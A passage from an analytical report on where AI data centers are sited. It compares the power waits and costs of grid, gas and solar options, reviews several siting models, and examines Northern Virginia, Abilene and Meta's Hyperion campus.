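The gap shrinks if the chips arrive after the first power does. If a company has to wait three years for its chips, a solar farm that is ready in two gains nothing from the extra year. In Colorado, solar would still be cheaper than a four-year grid connection, at $1.00 per kilowatt-hour against about $1.17. In a state with a three-year wait for a grid connection, solar would no longer have a useful lead, and the grid would be cheaper.

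A company with spare power at another campus can install the chips there, so a late site costs it close to nothing until its other sites are full.

#### Rental prices change

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* tracks the rental price of an H100. Its main series fell from $6.62 per hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed near $2.80. Contract prices rose from a range of $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026, when chips rented by the hour had sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 in October and the median advertised price at $3.53.

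The $2.40 assumption is within this range, but the low contract prices of late 2025 were close to the $1.61 median before subtracting costs. A company deciding in October 2025 could reasonably have chosen a different site from one deciding six months later.

Newer chips make delay more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median posted hourly price for the newest generation rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Newer chips also draw more power, so a campus holds fewer of them. If a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips peaks at about 14 kilowatts, against 8.5 for the H100 version, a gigawatt campus would have room for about 460,000 B200s. At $5.45 an hour each, they would earn $22 billion a year, a third more than the H100s. Some quotes are far higher, such as the $9.52 for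 a B200 in late November reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

#### The waits come from power plants

The grid waits are medians for power plants that began operating between 2018 and 2023, because nobody has collected comparable figures for large electricity users. Virginia's median is 3.75 years, about half the seven years Dominion has quoted to its largest customers.

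The error can also go in the other direction. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026), drawing on policy and industry sources, reports that power users wait five to eight years where the grid needs major reinforcement. The wait is 1 to 1.5 years at sites that grid planners choose for their spare capacity, if the campus accepts limits on its power use. A wait of five to eight years would strengthen the case for solar, but a wait of 1.5 years would eliminate it almost everywhere, because grid power would then be both available sooner and cheaper. The local wait is the input a developer most needs to replace with a written date from the utility.

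Newkirk and colleagues call the omission of network upgrade costs their model's most important simplification. Even the highest average connection cost for power plants in PJM, $599 per kilowatt, would add only about one cent per kilowatt-hour.

#### Solar and gas may not keep to their schedules

Building a solar project in two years is plausible at about 100 MW, but 6,800 MW of panels would be several times larger than any solar farm in the United States. The model assumes that the developer can find the land without delay. Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025), which argues for solar, concedes that operators will want "ironclad evidence" before relying on it. They could use ordinary AC equipment instead, and in Colorado solar would still be well ahead of the grid.

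Gas power can also be available sooner than the model assumes. Newkirk and colleagues considered new plants with turbines ordered from the manufacturer, not piston engines or rented turbines like those xAI used near Memphis. If gas took two years in Colorado, its speed-adjusted cost would be 65 cents, compared with 73 for DC solar. Gas could take about three months longer than solar and still match its speed-adjusted cost. At 2,801 of the 4,317 locations, a gas plant would need to open in less than three years to match solar. That is too soon for most new plants but quite possible with rented machines.

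#### The campus trains models on H100s

The modeled campus runs at almost constant power, as a long training run does. An inference campus has hours of low demand, so its operator sells only part of the computing it could supply. If customers used 60 percent of the chip-hours, each hour of capacity would be worth $1.44 instead of $2.40, again below the $1.61 median.

Reliability also matters more for inference. A supply that carries the full load in 99 percent of hours falls short in as many as 88 hours a year, mostly during long cloudy spells. In those hours, a company serving customers needs generators or a second campus to take over.

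### Three kinds of site for one gigawatt of inference

Suppose a company wants a gigawatt of inference for users in the eastern United States. It can build near them with a new transmission line, at a remote point on the existing grid, or beside its own generation, for which the comparison includes both gas and solar. It assumes the following:

- The campus holds 763,000 H100s, draws an average of 750 MW and uses 6.57 TWh a year. Each GPU-hour is worth $2.40.
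- Costs run for 15 years from the decision, about the length of the contracts that utilities now ask for, with a 7 percent discount rate and constant prices.
- The site near users is in Virginia, 50 km from them. It waits seven years, pays the state's industrial price and bears its share of a 300-mile line.
- The other sites are in Texas, about 2,000 km away. Each needs two new 500 km fiber routes and leases capacity on existing cables for the rest.
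- The remote grid site has the three-year wait and 5.5-cent price from the model, and needs no new long-distance line.
- Gas power costs 10.4 cents, the model's figure for a 500,000-GPU plant with fuel at about the Texas price. Solar power costs 27 cents, as in the Permian Basin.
- Buildings and chips cost the same everywhere, and users pay no more for faster replies.

| | Near users | Remote point on the grid | Beside a new gas plant | Beside solar and batteries |
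|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time, direct fiber | 0.6 ms | 24 ms | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| New fiber | $6 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Share of new line | $640 million | None | None | None |
| Wait for power | 7 years | 3 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Energy price per kWh | 8.3 cents | 5.5 cents | 10.4 cents | 27 cents |
| Computing lost while waiting | $89 billion | $44 billion | $56 billion | $30 billion |
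| Electricity over 15 years | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| **Total** | **$92 billion** | **$46 billion** | **$60 billion** | **$43 billion** |

Fiber and the transmission line together make up less than 1 percent of any total. Virginia's electricity price already includes some transmission, so adding the line counts part of that cost twice, but removing it would barely change the totals. The electricity bill for the site near users looks small only because the campus runs for eight of the 15 years.

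The $3 billion difference between the solar and remote grid sites is too small to mean much. It is about 7 percent of either total, and delaying the solar farm by less than three months would erase it.

### What flips the order

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the totals in billions of dollars.

| Change | Near users | Remote grid | Gas | Solar | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
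| None | 92 | 46 | 60 | 43 | Solar |
| GPU-hour worth $4.00 | 152 | 75 | 98 | 63 | Solar |
| GPU-hour worth $1.50 | 59 | 30 | 39 | 32 | Remote grid |
| GPU-hour worth $0.50 | 21 | 12 | 16 | 20 | Remote grid |
| Remote grid takes 5 years | 92 | 70 | 60 | 43 | Solar |
| Solar takes 3 years | 92 | 46 | 60 | 56 | Remote grid |
| Small gas turbines in 2 years, at 15.5 cents | 92 | 46 | 38 | 43 | Gas |
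| Flexible connection near users in 18 months | 28 | 46 | 60 | 43 | Near users |
| Grid electricity costs twice as much | 94 | 48 | 60 | 43 | Solar |
| Solar power costs 35 cents | 92 | 46 | 60 | 47 | Remote grid |

The wait for electricity affects the ranking most, and any of the four options can be the cheapest if it gets electricity first. The energy price only decides between solar and the remote grid site, whose total costs are close. Solar loses once its power costs more than about 32 cents, as it would in much of the eastern half of the country. The site near users would lose even with free electricity, since its total would still be about $90 billion.

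The value of a GPU-hour also mainly affects the choice between solar and the remote grid site. Solar is better if a GPU-hour is worth more than about $1.94, and the remote grid site is better if it is worth less. After subtracting the cost of the chips and buildings, an inference company's value per GPU-hour is likely to be below $1.94, so the remote grid site is the better choice if a utility will commit to connecting it within three years. That is a demanding condition for a gigawatt, and if the connection takes five years, the site is worse than even a new gas plant.

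Distance to users matters most when both sites would wait equally long for power. If the site near users could also get power in three years, it would cost $1.8 billion more than the remote grid site over the 15 years. That is less than 2 percent of what its chips would earn, so a company whose customers would pay 2 percent more for faster replies should build near them. Getting power seven weeks sooner at the site near users would also make up the difference.

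A company can open a campus on expensive temporary power and switch to the grid when the connection arrives, provided it has permits for the temporary plant and a firm date for the connection. Running the whole campus on temporary power for a year at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the $16 billion the company could earn from its chips.

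## What planning models recommend

The four one-gigawatt options compared above came from a few hand-picked places. A planning model searches hundreds or thousands of places for the cheapest set of sites. The modeler estimates what it costs to build and run a data center in each place, then sets limits on the power, water and land each place can supply, on what the lines between places can carry, and on how far data may travel. Software called a solver finds the plan with the lowest total cost within those limits.

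Suppose a company needs 300 MW. A city site costs $10 million per megawatt, and its grid has 100 MW to spare. A remote site 2,000 km away costs $11 million per megawatt and has 400 MW to spare.

| Limits in the model | Built in the city | Built at the remote site | Not built |
|---|---|---|---|
| City grid limit, 100 ms round trip | 100 MW | 200 MW | None |
| City grid limit, 10 ms round trip | 100 MW | None | 200 MW |
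| No city grid limit | 300 MW | None | None |

The prices are the same in all three rows, so the limits alone decide where the computers go.

### Moving new capacity around the world

Qu and colleagues applied this method worldwide for 2030. They started from 12,445 existing clusters of data centers and added the growth in four IEA scenarios, ranging from slow (Headwinds) to fast (Lift-Off). They combined these with nine climate-policy scenarios, which change the mix of power plants. They also estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and mapped more than 240,000 high-voltage lines, along with gas pipelines and fiber routes.

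In the model, a data center either buys grid power or runs off the grid on its own generators and batteries. The model adds up yearly construction and running costs, plus a penalty for each watt of planned capacity that it cannot power at any site. The penalty plays a similar role to the value of lost computing in Newkirk and colleagues' formula, but it does not grow with the length of the wait. Supply must match demand in every hour. The model excludes places where capital costs more than a data center is likely to earn.

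The delay rules let most computing move, within limits. In the model, AI-type servers use only 15 percent of data-center electricity. With the shares given earlier, about 12 percent of all computing can go anywhere, 83 percent can move to any site within the 100 ms limit, and 5 percent has to stay local.

| Result for 2030 | Expanding power near demand | Moving the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world data-center capacity still delayed | 10–15% | Under 1% |
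| Construction cost per watt, Headwinds, against islanded sites near demand | $17.70 | $9.60 |
| Yearly CO₂ from new data centers | 185 million tonnes | 115 million tonnes |
| Extra transmission capacity needed | 34–67 GW | Avoided |

The first row reflects the paper's main result, that moving the computing would connect more than 95 percent of the delayed capacity. Across the scenarios, construction costs fall by 44 to 47 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent.

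Nearly 90 percent of the relocated capacity comes from the United States and Europe. In the Headwinds scenario, Canada receives 47 percent of it because of its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land, and Norway receives 18 percent. In the Lift-Off scenario, the good sites fill up, Canada's share falls to 29 percent, and much of Europe's overflow goes to the Middle East.

Fiber adds little to the cost. New links add at most about $0.18 per watt, even in the regions with the poorest connections, while a shortage of grid capacity adds as much as $1.13 per watt in North America.

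### What the 95 percent depends on

The result is weakest for Canada, which receives more relocated capacity than any other country. Qu and colleagues map the grid line by line in 24 countries with large data-center markets and treat every other country's power system, including Canada's, as a single point. In the model, a campus in Toronto can therefore use spare power from a dam in British Columbia, although the two places belong to separate grids with little connection between them. The countries of the Arabian Peninsula are also modeled as single points. The Nordic results are firmer because Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark are all mapped line by line.

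The model also solves for one year and leaves out turbine deliveries, permits and connection studies at the receiving sites. More than 60 percent of the new capacity in the Nordic countries runs on its own generation, which someone would have to order and build by 2030. The 95 percent figure therefore measures how much of the delayed capacity would fit elsewhere, but not whether the power would arrive on time.

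The construction saving applies only to companies that would otherwise build an islanded campus near demand, with its own generators on expensive land, at $17.70 per watt. A company that would otherwise wait for an ordinary grid connection would not save the $8.10 difference. The figures also exclude servers, which Epoch AI's figures imply cost $15 billion per gigawatt. Including them brings the totals for a gigawatt to $32.7 billion and $24.6 billion, which cuts the saving from 46 percent to 25 percent.

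Avoiding the power lines saves less money than their capacity suggests. Qu and colleagues assume each line would be 200 km long. By Tackett's estimates, 11 to 21 lines at 765 kV could carry 34 to 67 GW over that distance and would cost roughly $7.5 billion to $14 billion. That is less than the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, so the main benefit of avoiding the lines is saving time.

Delay has little effect on the result, as the test with a 50 ms limit showed. Many of the largest moves are fairly short, from the United States to Canada and from western Europe to the Nordic countries. National borders could matter much more, because almost all the moves the paper reports cross one. The model leaves out data security and the risk of depending on another country for computing. It also gives no results for moves within a single country, which would be more useful to an American company that has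 to keep its data in the United States.

Qu and colleagues set no limit on fiber capacity either, because cable owners use only about half of what their undersea cables could carry. That assumption is safe for text. At the middle estimate of 3.2 Tbps per gigawatt, 67 GW of campuses would send about 214 Tbps, spread over many routes. If the same campuses answered questions about uploaded video, they would receive nearly 7,000 Tbps. Qu and colleagues also checked individual routes and found that a few, including a cable system in the Caribbean, could fill up under heavy use of images and video.

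The amount of delayed capacity depends strongly on climate policy. Stricter policies add more wind and solar power, which need more room on power lines and leave less for data centers. This effect is especially strong in India, South Africa and Japan. Which countries send and receive computing changes much less.

### Why a study of China found no economic gain

China's national Eastern Data, Western Computing plan aims to move computing from the crowded east to the energy-rich west. *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2025) assesses the effects of moving half the computing on each of three routes under this plan, compared with keeping it in the east and sending western power to it over existing lines. The study does not search for the best sites.

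| Route | Energy saved | Change in CO₂ | Grid emissions per kWh, east → west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing to Inner Mongolia | 9.8% | +24.9% | 661 → 917 g |
| Shanghai to Sichuan | 4.8% | −79.6% | 532 → 112 g |
| Guangzhou to Guizhou | 12.5% | −10.7% | Nearly equal |

All three routes save energy because they avoid the losses from sending power over long lines. Cooling also takes less energy in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, but slightly more in Sichuan. Moving the data uses very little energy.

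Carbon emissions depend on the power plants at each end of the route. On the Beijing route, the computing moves to a grid that burns more coal, which adds 1,612,000 tonnes of CO₂. Avoiding line losses saves 454,000 tonnes and sending the data adds 6,000, for a net increase of 1,164,000 tonnes. The route would start to cut emissions if the gap between the two grids' emissions shrank from about 255 to 85 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour.

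The result for Beijing depends on an accounting choice. The eastern data centers run on western power in the energy calculation but on the east's average mix in the carbon calculation. If Beijing's data centers actually use electricity from Inner Mongolia, they cause coal emissions there regardless of their location, and moving them would cut carbon by saving energy. By the same logic, most of the large carbon saving on the Sichuan route would disappear, because Shanghai would already be using Sichuan's hydropower. Average grid emissions are a poor guide to the emissions a new load adds.

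Zhang and colleagues found no economic gain on any route, even with government subsidies. Their typical 10 MW data center uses 114 GWh a year, and building a second one costs $15.6 million a year. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the best route would save about $1.4 million a year in energy. If a western province also halved the electricity price, the total saving would rise to about $6.4 million a year, less than half the annual cost of the second data center.

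The two studies reach different answers mainly because Zhang and colleagues move work that existing data centers already handle, so the company pays for a western building while the eastern one stands partly empty. Qu and colleagues place only new capacity, which a company has to build somewhere, so a remote campus replaces one it would have built near users. Zhang and colleagues themselves find no gain "unless new data centers need to be built anyway."

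They also differ in which work they move. The Chinese plan moves storage, backup and other jobs that can wait, and keeps web search and video calls in the east, while Qu and colleagues allow most online services to move as well. The studies largely agree that the effect on carbon emissions depends on the destination. In Qu and colleagues' model, moving capacity from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, but moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 17 million. The model minimizes cost, and the researchers calculate the emissions afterward.

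The studies also assume different amounts of energy for moving data. Qu and colleagues use 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, while Zhang and colleagues use 0.001 kWh over 700 km of existing network. The higher figure probably makes Qu and colleagues' estimate of 13 million tonnes of emissions from data transmission too high, so their estimate of the carbon saved may be slightly too low.

### Why a model of the PJM grid still favors Virginia

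In *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers*, Shao, Yu and Wong (2025) modeled 15 years of joint planning for data centers and power plants across the PJM grid. Their model minimizes the cost of building and running both, plus a price on carbon that starts at $22 per short ton. It also counts the carbon emitted in making solar panels, servers and buildings. They tested each plan against 50 possible futures for demand, wind and sunshine.

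If demand for AI is high, PJM could host up to 55 GW of data centers in 2040, including 32.5 GW in Dominion's zone in Virginia. Northern Illinois comes second with 5.9 GW. In the baseline case, Virginia still gets 25.3 GW. Shao and colleagues attribute Virginia's large share to its energy resources, fiber and undersea cables, and strong links to the rest of the grid.

This is hard to reconcile with Dominion's waiting times. The mismatch arises because Shao and colleagues reduce PJM to 21 zones and treat each zone as a single point. Their model limits flows on lines between zones but not on lines inside them, so it misses the local congestion that makes data centers in Northern Virginia wait, a limitation they acknowledge. Their delay limit of 10 ms in each direction allows a distance of about 1,960 km, and PJM is only about 1,200 km across, so the limit probably doesn't rule out any location.

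The growth rates also look too high. Reaching 25.3 GW by 2040 would take about 1.4 GW of growth a year, more than four times what Dominion added in 2024, and Dominion itself forecasts only 16.6 GW in 2046. The high-demand plan adds no gas plants and raises wind, solar and storage from 21 GW to 389 GW, an increase of about 25 GW a year. Any delay in building them would delay the data centers too.

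Virginia's lead also depends on the carbon price. The cheap but carbon-intensive regions host more than 40 GW of data centers when the price is 20 percent lower and about 28 GW when it is 20 percent higher, with the rest moving to cleaner regions.

Models that plan data centers and the grid together give regulators a more useful result. Shao and colleagues compared a joint plan with one in which data center companies choose sites based on local prices and emissions while grid planners work separately. In a one-year test, the joint plan cut investment by 12.6 percent and operating costs by 8.3 percent. No single body in PJM has the authority to carry out such a plan, but the savings suggest what better coordination might be worth.

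### The cheapest county for one data center

Vabson and colleagues compared 3,066 counties in the continental United States to find the cheapest place for one 200 MW data center. Their model adds the cost of power lines, a substation, fiber, water and on-site generation to the cost of grid electricity over 20 years. It also includes penalties for wasted solar and wind power and for using scarce water.

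Counties in the South and East generally came out cheapest. In the lowest-cost county, the data center combined on-site solar with grid power and sold its surplus. Costs fell steadily as the researchers allowed solar and wind to supply more of the load.

That last result is doubtful. The model represents a year with four average days, so it leaves out the run of cloudy days that made off-grid solar so expensive in Vernon's calculation. It uses a discount rate of 1.2 percent, at which each dollar of solar panels costs about 5.7 cents a year over 20 years, compared with 9.4 cents at the 7 percent that Newkirk and colleagues used. The printed formula also adds one year's payment on equipment to 20 years of running costs. If the model's code does the same, it greatly understates the cost of solar panels relative to grid power.

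The study sets no delay limit and leaves out land prices, wages and natural hazards. It includes the cost of a new line to the site but not the time needed to build it, so a county with a seven-year wait can still rank well. Its rankings are a starting point for comparing prices but a poor guide to where a company could open soonest.

| Study | What it minimizes | Where it can build | Its answer |
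|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Cost plus a penalty for delayed capacity | 149 countries | Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula |
| Shao and colleagues | Cost plus a price on carbon | 21 zones in PJM | Mostly Virginia |
| Vabson and colleagues | Cost plus water and waste penalties, for one site | 3,066 US counties | The South and East |

The models disagree partly because of the differences shown in the third column. The PJM model cannot place a campus in Quebec, and the county model places only one data center, so it never fills a good location.

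### What siting models can and cannot show

Researchers can learn which limits matter by changing one assumption in a siting model and checking whether the recommended sites change. These tests are more informative than any single map the model produces. Using them, Qu and colleagues found that a stricter delay limit changes little, and Shao and colleagues found that a modest change in the carbon price moves many gigawatts of capacity.

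The models are much worse at determining whether a particular site can get power. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* examined this question on an artificial 2,000-point grid modeled on the one in Texas. The researchers tested a campus at one point after another, much as a utility does in a connection study, then simulated the power market with the campus in place.

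| Campus | Points that can take a steady load | If the campus cuts its use at peak hours | If it moves that use to other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 193 | 226 | 210 |
| 2 GW | 57 | 68 | 69 |

Fewer than one point in ten could take a gigawatt, and a model that treats Texas as a few zones would not show which ones. The 193 points could not all take a gigawatt at once, because the first campus would use capacity that nearby points share. The artificial grid uses demand from 2020, so the real grid probably has less room now. Many more points could take 300 MW or less, which is a good reason for a company to consider several smaller sites.

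Some models take the locations of data centers as given. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) places most of Texas's new data centers near its large cities and models how to supply them with power. In the model, generation capacity grows by 84 percent from 2025 to 2031, while transmission capacity grows by about 1 percent. Building solar and gas plants near the cities is cheaper than building wind and solar farms in windier or sunnier places and adding transmission lines. This result supports building generation near demand, but the model could not test moving the data centers instead.

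Modelers can also build their preferences into a model as a numerical weight. *IM3 Projected US Data Center Locations*, a set of projections to 2035 from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), gives closeness to existing markets a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent and the remaining weight to local cost. All five versions exclude land more than 2 km from a substation or from the service area of a high-speed fiber provider, so none can place a campus on a remote wind farm. The projections also omit tax deals with cities and agreements on grid capacity, because these are usually private. PNNL's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) says the projections follow common siting preferences, so they are better at showing where companies will probably look than where they should.

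Companies' announced plans suggest that the carbon savings in these models will not happen by themselves. In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) attribute about 97 percent of the expected growth in pollution from American data centers between 2024 and 2030 to higher electricity use and 3 percent to changes in location. They conclude that policies to influence location would do little, but their calculation supports only the narrower claim that the locations companies have announced are about as polluting as the old ones. It does not test what would happen if companies chose much cleaner grids, such as the Canadian ones in Qu and colleagues' model.

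Planners can use these models to shortlist regions, preferably by comparing several with different limits. To choose a site, they also need a study of the actual substation and a connection date from the utility, which these models can't provide.

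## Where data centers have been built

Most American data centers are in or around cities. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, 2026) maps 4,283 operating and planned data centers from a commercial database. *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon, puts 97.5 percent of them in metropolitan or micropolitan statistical areas. The federal government builds these areas from whole counties, including those whose residents commute to the central city or town, so they contain farmland as well as downtowns. The Census Bureau's urban areas are drawn more narrowly around densely settled land. Of the data centers, 73.5 percent are inside an urban area, and 92.9 percent are inside or within 5 km of one.

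### Why power plants predict where city data centers are

The capacity of a city's power plants is the best predictor of how many data centers it has. The researchers collected ten features of 910 cities (metropolitan and micropolitan areas) and fitted a negative binomial regression, which suits counts when most places have few or none and some have hundreds. They put the features on the same scale so the coefficients can be compared.

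Each coefficient is an exponent of e. Power plant capacity has a coefficient of 1.324, so a city whose capacity is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above another's has e^1.324, or about 3.8, times as many data centers if their other features are the same. The researchers then repeated the test on 2,137 counties.

| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Data centers in a city | Data centers in a county |
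|---|---|---|
| Power plant capacity | × 3.8 | × 1.6 |
| Share of jobs in IT, adjusted for population | × 2.1 | × 1.4 |
| Broadband quality | × 1.6 | × 2.8 |
| Retired coal plants | × 1.2 | × 1.1 |
| State tax incentives | × 1.1 | No clear effect |
| Natural hazards | × 0.6 | No clear effect |
| Stress on the local grid | No clear effect | × 0.6 |
| Water stress | No clear effect | No clear effect |

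Power plants can be important to where data centers are built even though the sites are urban, because large cities have a lot of generation in their surrounding counties. In Porfiri's *The Data Center Treasure Hunt*, the study's lead researcher argues that rural grids are unlikely to support data centers' heavy, continuous loads. The result also partly reflects city size, because the researchers adjusted IT employment for population but did not adjust plant capacity.

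Plant capacity also fails to explain the largest cluster. The Washington area has 610 data centers, more than any other, but it is not among the ten cities where plant capacity adds most to the predicted number. Houston, which tops that list, is not among the ten areas with the most data centers. A data center can use a power plant in another county through the grid, which may be why broadband overtakes plant capacity in the county test. The study is good evidence that builders want a strong grid and good data connections, but weak evidence that they want to build next to a power plant.

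Closed coal plants have a small effect in the regression, but the share of data centers near them is rising. Areas that the government has designated because of a coal closure hold 3.0 percent of operating data centers and 6.5 percent of those under development. A closed plant leaves behind a large grid connection that a new project can reuse. In Homer City, Pennsylvania, developers plan a 4.4 GW gas plant and data center campus on the site of what was the state's largest coal plant, where the 345 kV substation remains. The project had not announced any tenants by early 2026, according to *Hype or Hyperscale*, a report by the grid data company Grid Status.

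### Counting buildings and counting gigawatts

A count gives a 4 MW building the same weight as a gigawatt campus. Where Ancona and colleagues had data on size, the average was often far above the median:

| State | Average capacity | Median capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 306 MW | 4 MW |
| Iowa | 176 MW | 9 MW |
| Texas | 175 MW | 30 MW |
| Virginia | 114 MW | 48 MW |

A few very large projects account for most of the capacity in Louisiana and Iowa. The 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 280 times the capacity of Louisiana's median data center. The urban category is broad enough to include both that campus and a server building in Manhattan, because Abilene is the center of its own metropolitan area.

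Planned data centers are much more rural than existing ones. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* uses the same commercial database, as of February 2026, and the Census Bureau's narrower map. It finds that 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas and 39 percent of planned ones are in counties that have none today. Pew's operating and planned sites together are about 69 percent urban, close to the 73.5 percent that Ancona and colleagues found with the same kind of map. That single figure therefore does not show the shift toward rural sites.

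The increase in the rural share is smaller under a stricter definition. The Daily Yonder's *Mapping rural data center development finds growing opposition* counts a site as rural only if it is outside every metropolitan area. About 6 percent of operating data centers and 12 percent of those approved or under construction meet that definition, so the rural share doubles here too. The data are incomplete, covering only 529 operating sites. The typical rural site was about four miles from a line of 345 kV or more, so rural sites also tend to be close to the existing high-voltage grid.

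### A global forecast of clusters

Worldwide, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, describe a shift from dispersed data centers near users to concentrated clusters of AI sites. They studied six companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. The existing sites come from a financial database. Many of the new AI sites are predictions, which the researchers made in three steps:

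1. They collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 and indexed them for search.
2. For each company, they retrieved passages about its plans and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, where it was likely to expand between 2025 and 2030.
3. They scored each region by multiplying how relevant the passages were by how positive their tone was, then divided by the total for all regions to get a probability.

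A language model also identified the reasons for choosing each region, such as renewable energy or tax breaks, by reading these documents. These reasons reflect what companies and journalists have written about sites more than what decided the choice, and companies tend to write more about clean power than about when a utility can connect a site to the grid.

In the forecast, more than 90 percent of the six companies' AI computing is in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and nearly two-thirds of their electricity demand is in fewer than ten states and countries. Their demand in the middle scenario exceeds 15 TWh a year in each of Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland. In Ireland, their data centers would use almost half as much electricity as the country generates.

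The forecast has several weaknesses. Tone scores run from −1 to +1, so the formula can give a region a negative probability. The researchers found that their projected total of 239 to 295 TWh in 2030 fits the IEA's forecast, but this does not show whether the locations are right. Ireland's place among the leading hubs is doubtful, since the Dublin area is closed to new connections until about 2028.

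The clustering that Chen and colleagues describe is compatible with the American move into new counties, because the same few countries and states can receive most of the capacity while the campuses inside them spread out. The American record is firmer evidence of this spread because it relies on sites that developers have announced.

### Three American sites

| | Northern Virginia | Abilene, Texas | Hyperion, Louisiana |
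|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 4 GW of peak demand in Dominion's territory in 2025 | 1.2 GW planned | 2.5 GW at first, with plans for over 5 GW |
| Power | Dominion's grid | The Texas grid and gas turbines on site | Entergy's grid, with a new gas plant next door |
| Main work | Cloud services, streaming and social media | AI training and inference | AI training |
| Fiber | Dense networks, a main attraction | Not among the main stated reasons | Not among the main stated reasons |
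| Round trip to New York on direct fiber | About 5 ms | About 30 ms | About 22 ms |
| What decided the site | Fiber and nearby customers, then existing data centers | Land, wind, gas and a 345 kV line | A 500 kV line and a willing utility |

#### Northern Virginia

At the start of 2020, Northern Virginia had more than half of the country's built and planned data center capacity, according to *Data Center Nation* (Rabb and Banister, 2026), a feature for the property news site Bisnow. Streaming and social media companies wanted to be near users and dense fiber networks. Only a few years ago, a data center of 12 to 30 MW counted as large, and a city grid could supply many of them. Today a single building typically holds 60 to 100 MW of computing, and a campus has several such buildings.

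In July 2022 Dominion told developers that it could not deliver power to some new projects. Builders moved outward along the region's transmission lines, first to neighboring Prince William County, which now has more than 1.5 GW, and then along the highway to Richmond. Others left the state. Rabb and Banister describe similar moves elsewhere. Developers short of power in Silicon Valley went to Hillsboro, Oregon, and later to Reno and Las Vegas. Developers also went to Columbus, Ohio, where the utility had surplus electricity because it had planned for factories that never came.

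Pew counts 287 planned data centers in Virginia, the most of any state. Cloud companies need new buildings close to their existing ones to copy data quickly, but a planned site in Virginia may not get power for years.

#### Abilene

The first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, is in Abilene, about three hours' drive west of Dallas. Crusoe, which is building the campus, plans eight buildings on cheap, flat land near a 345 kV line. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and the first two buildings were running by the end of September 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.6 GW was operating. Epoch AI's newsletter version gives 0.3 GW, but both versions count four of the eight buildings as operating, which fits the higher figure.

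Crusoe has promoted the site's access to wind power that would otherwise go to waste. Grid Status added up the wasted output of wind farms west of Abilene and found that it would not meet the campus's demand even in the windiest weeks. Most of the waste happens in spring, when demand is low and strong winds produce enough power to fill the transmission lines. The campus therefore draws on the wider grid, along with ten gas turbines that can together supply 368 MW, less than a third of the planned load. The turbines replace diesel backup generators and can run when grid power is expensive.

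Abilene also shows that a remote campus can run inference as well as train models. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reported in 2025 that the campus network would serve both, and the first buildings did both while the rest of the campus was under construction. By the middle estimate for text, the campus would send about 3.8 Tbps if all 1.2 GW were used for inference, less than a tenth of what one fiber pair can carry.

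OpenAI has since decided against expanding there. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) reported that the canceled expansion was 600 MW and that OpenAI would build the capacity at other sites. Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site. The location, which had power, kept its value when the first customer withdrew, but the change left the grid operator's forecast wrong for several months.

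Some capacity figures for the Abilene area are probably too high. Rabb and Banister write that the area has three times as much capacity under development as all of Northern Virginia has in operation, which would put Abilene at around 12 GW. Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate campus, the Microsoft site and a 2 GW campus just across the county line total 4.1 GW. The larger number must include early-stage proposals.

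#### Hyperion

Meta is building Hyperion in Richland Parish, a rural part of northeastern Louisiana with fewer than 20,000 people. Grid Status thinks Meta probably chose the site because a 500 kV line runs nearby and the local utility, Entergy, was willing to build what the campus needed. Entergy plans a 2,262 MW gas plant next to the site, and Meta has agreed to pay for another 1,500 MW of solar power, some of it possibly with batteries. Entergy owns both power plants and lines, so it can plan them together for one customer.

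The campus still needs more transmission. Two new 500 kV substations will cost $1.21 billion, and a 60-mile line elsewhere in the state will cost about $470 million. The total is about 2.8 percent of the $60 billion that a 2.5 GW campus would cost at Epoch AI's prices. Meta will pay for the substation that connects the campus, but all of Entergy's Louisiana customers will share the cost of the line, which the utility says benefits everyone. The regional planners who approved the line said it was needed because of the data center's load.

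Hyperion is an ordinary utility customer with very large new equipment, although the gas plant next door makes it look co-located. The grid will back it up when the plant stops. Its initial load equals about 7.5 percent of 2025 peak demand across the surrounding grid region, which covers Louisiana and parts of three neighboring states.

### China's western data centers

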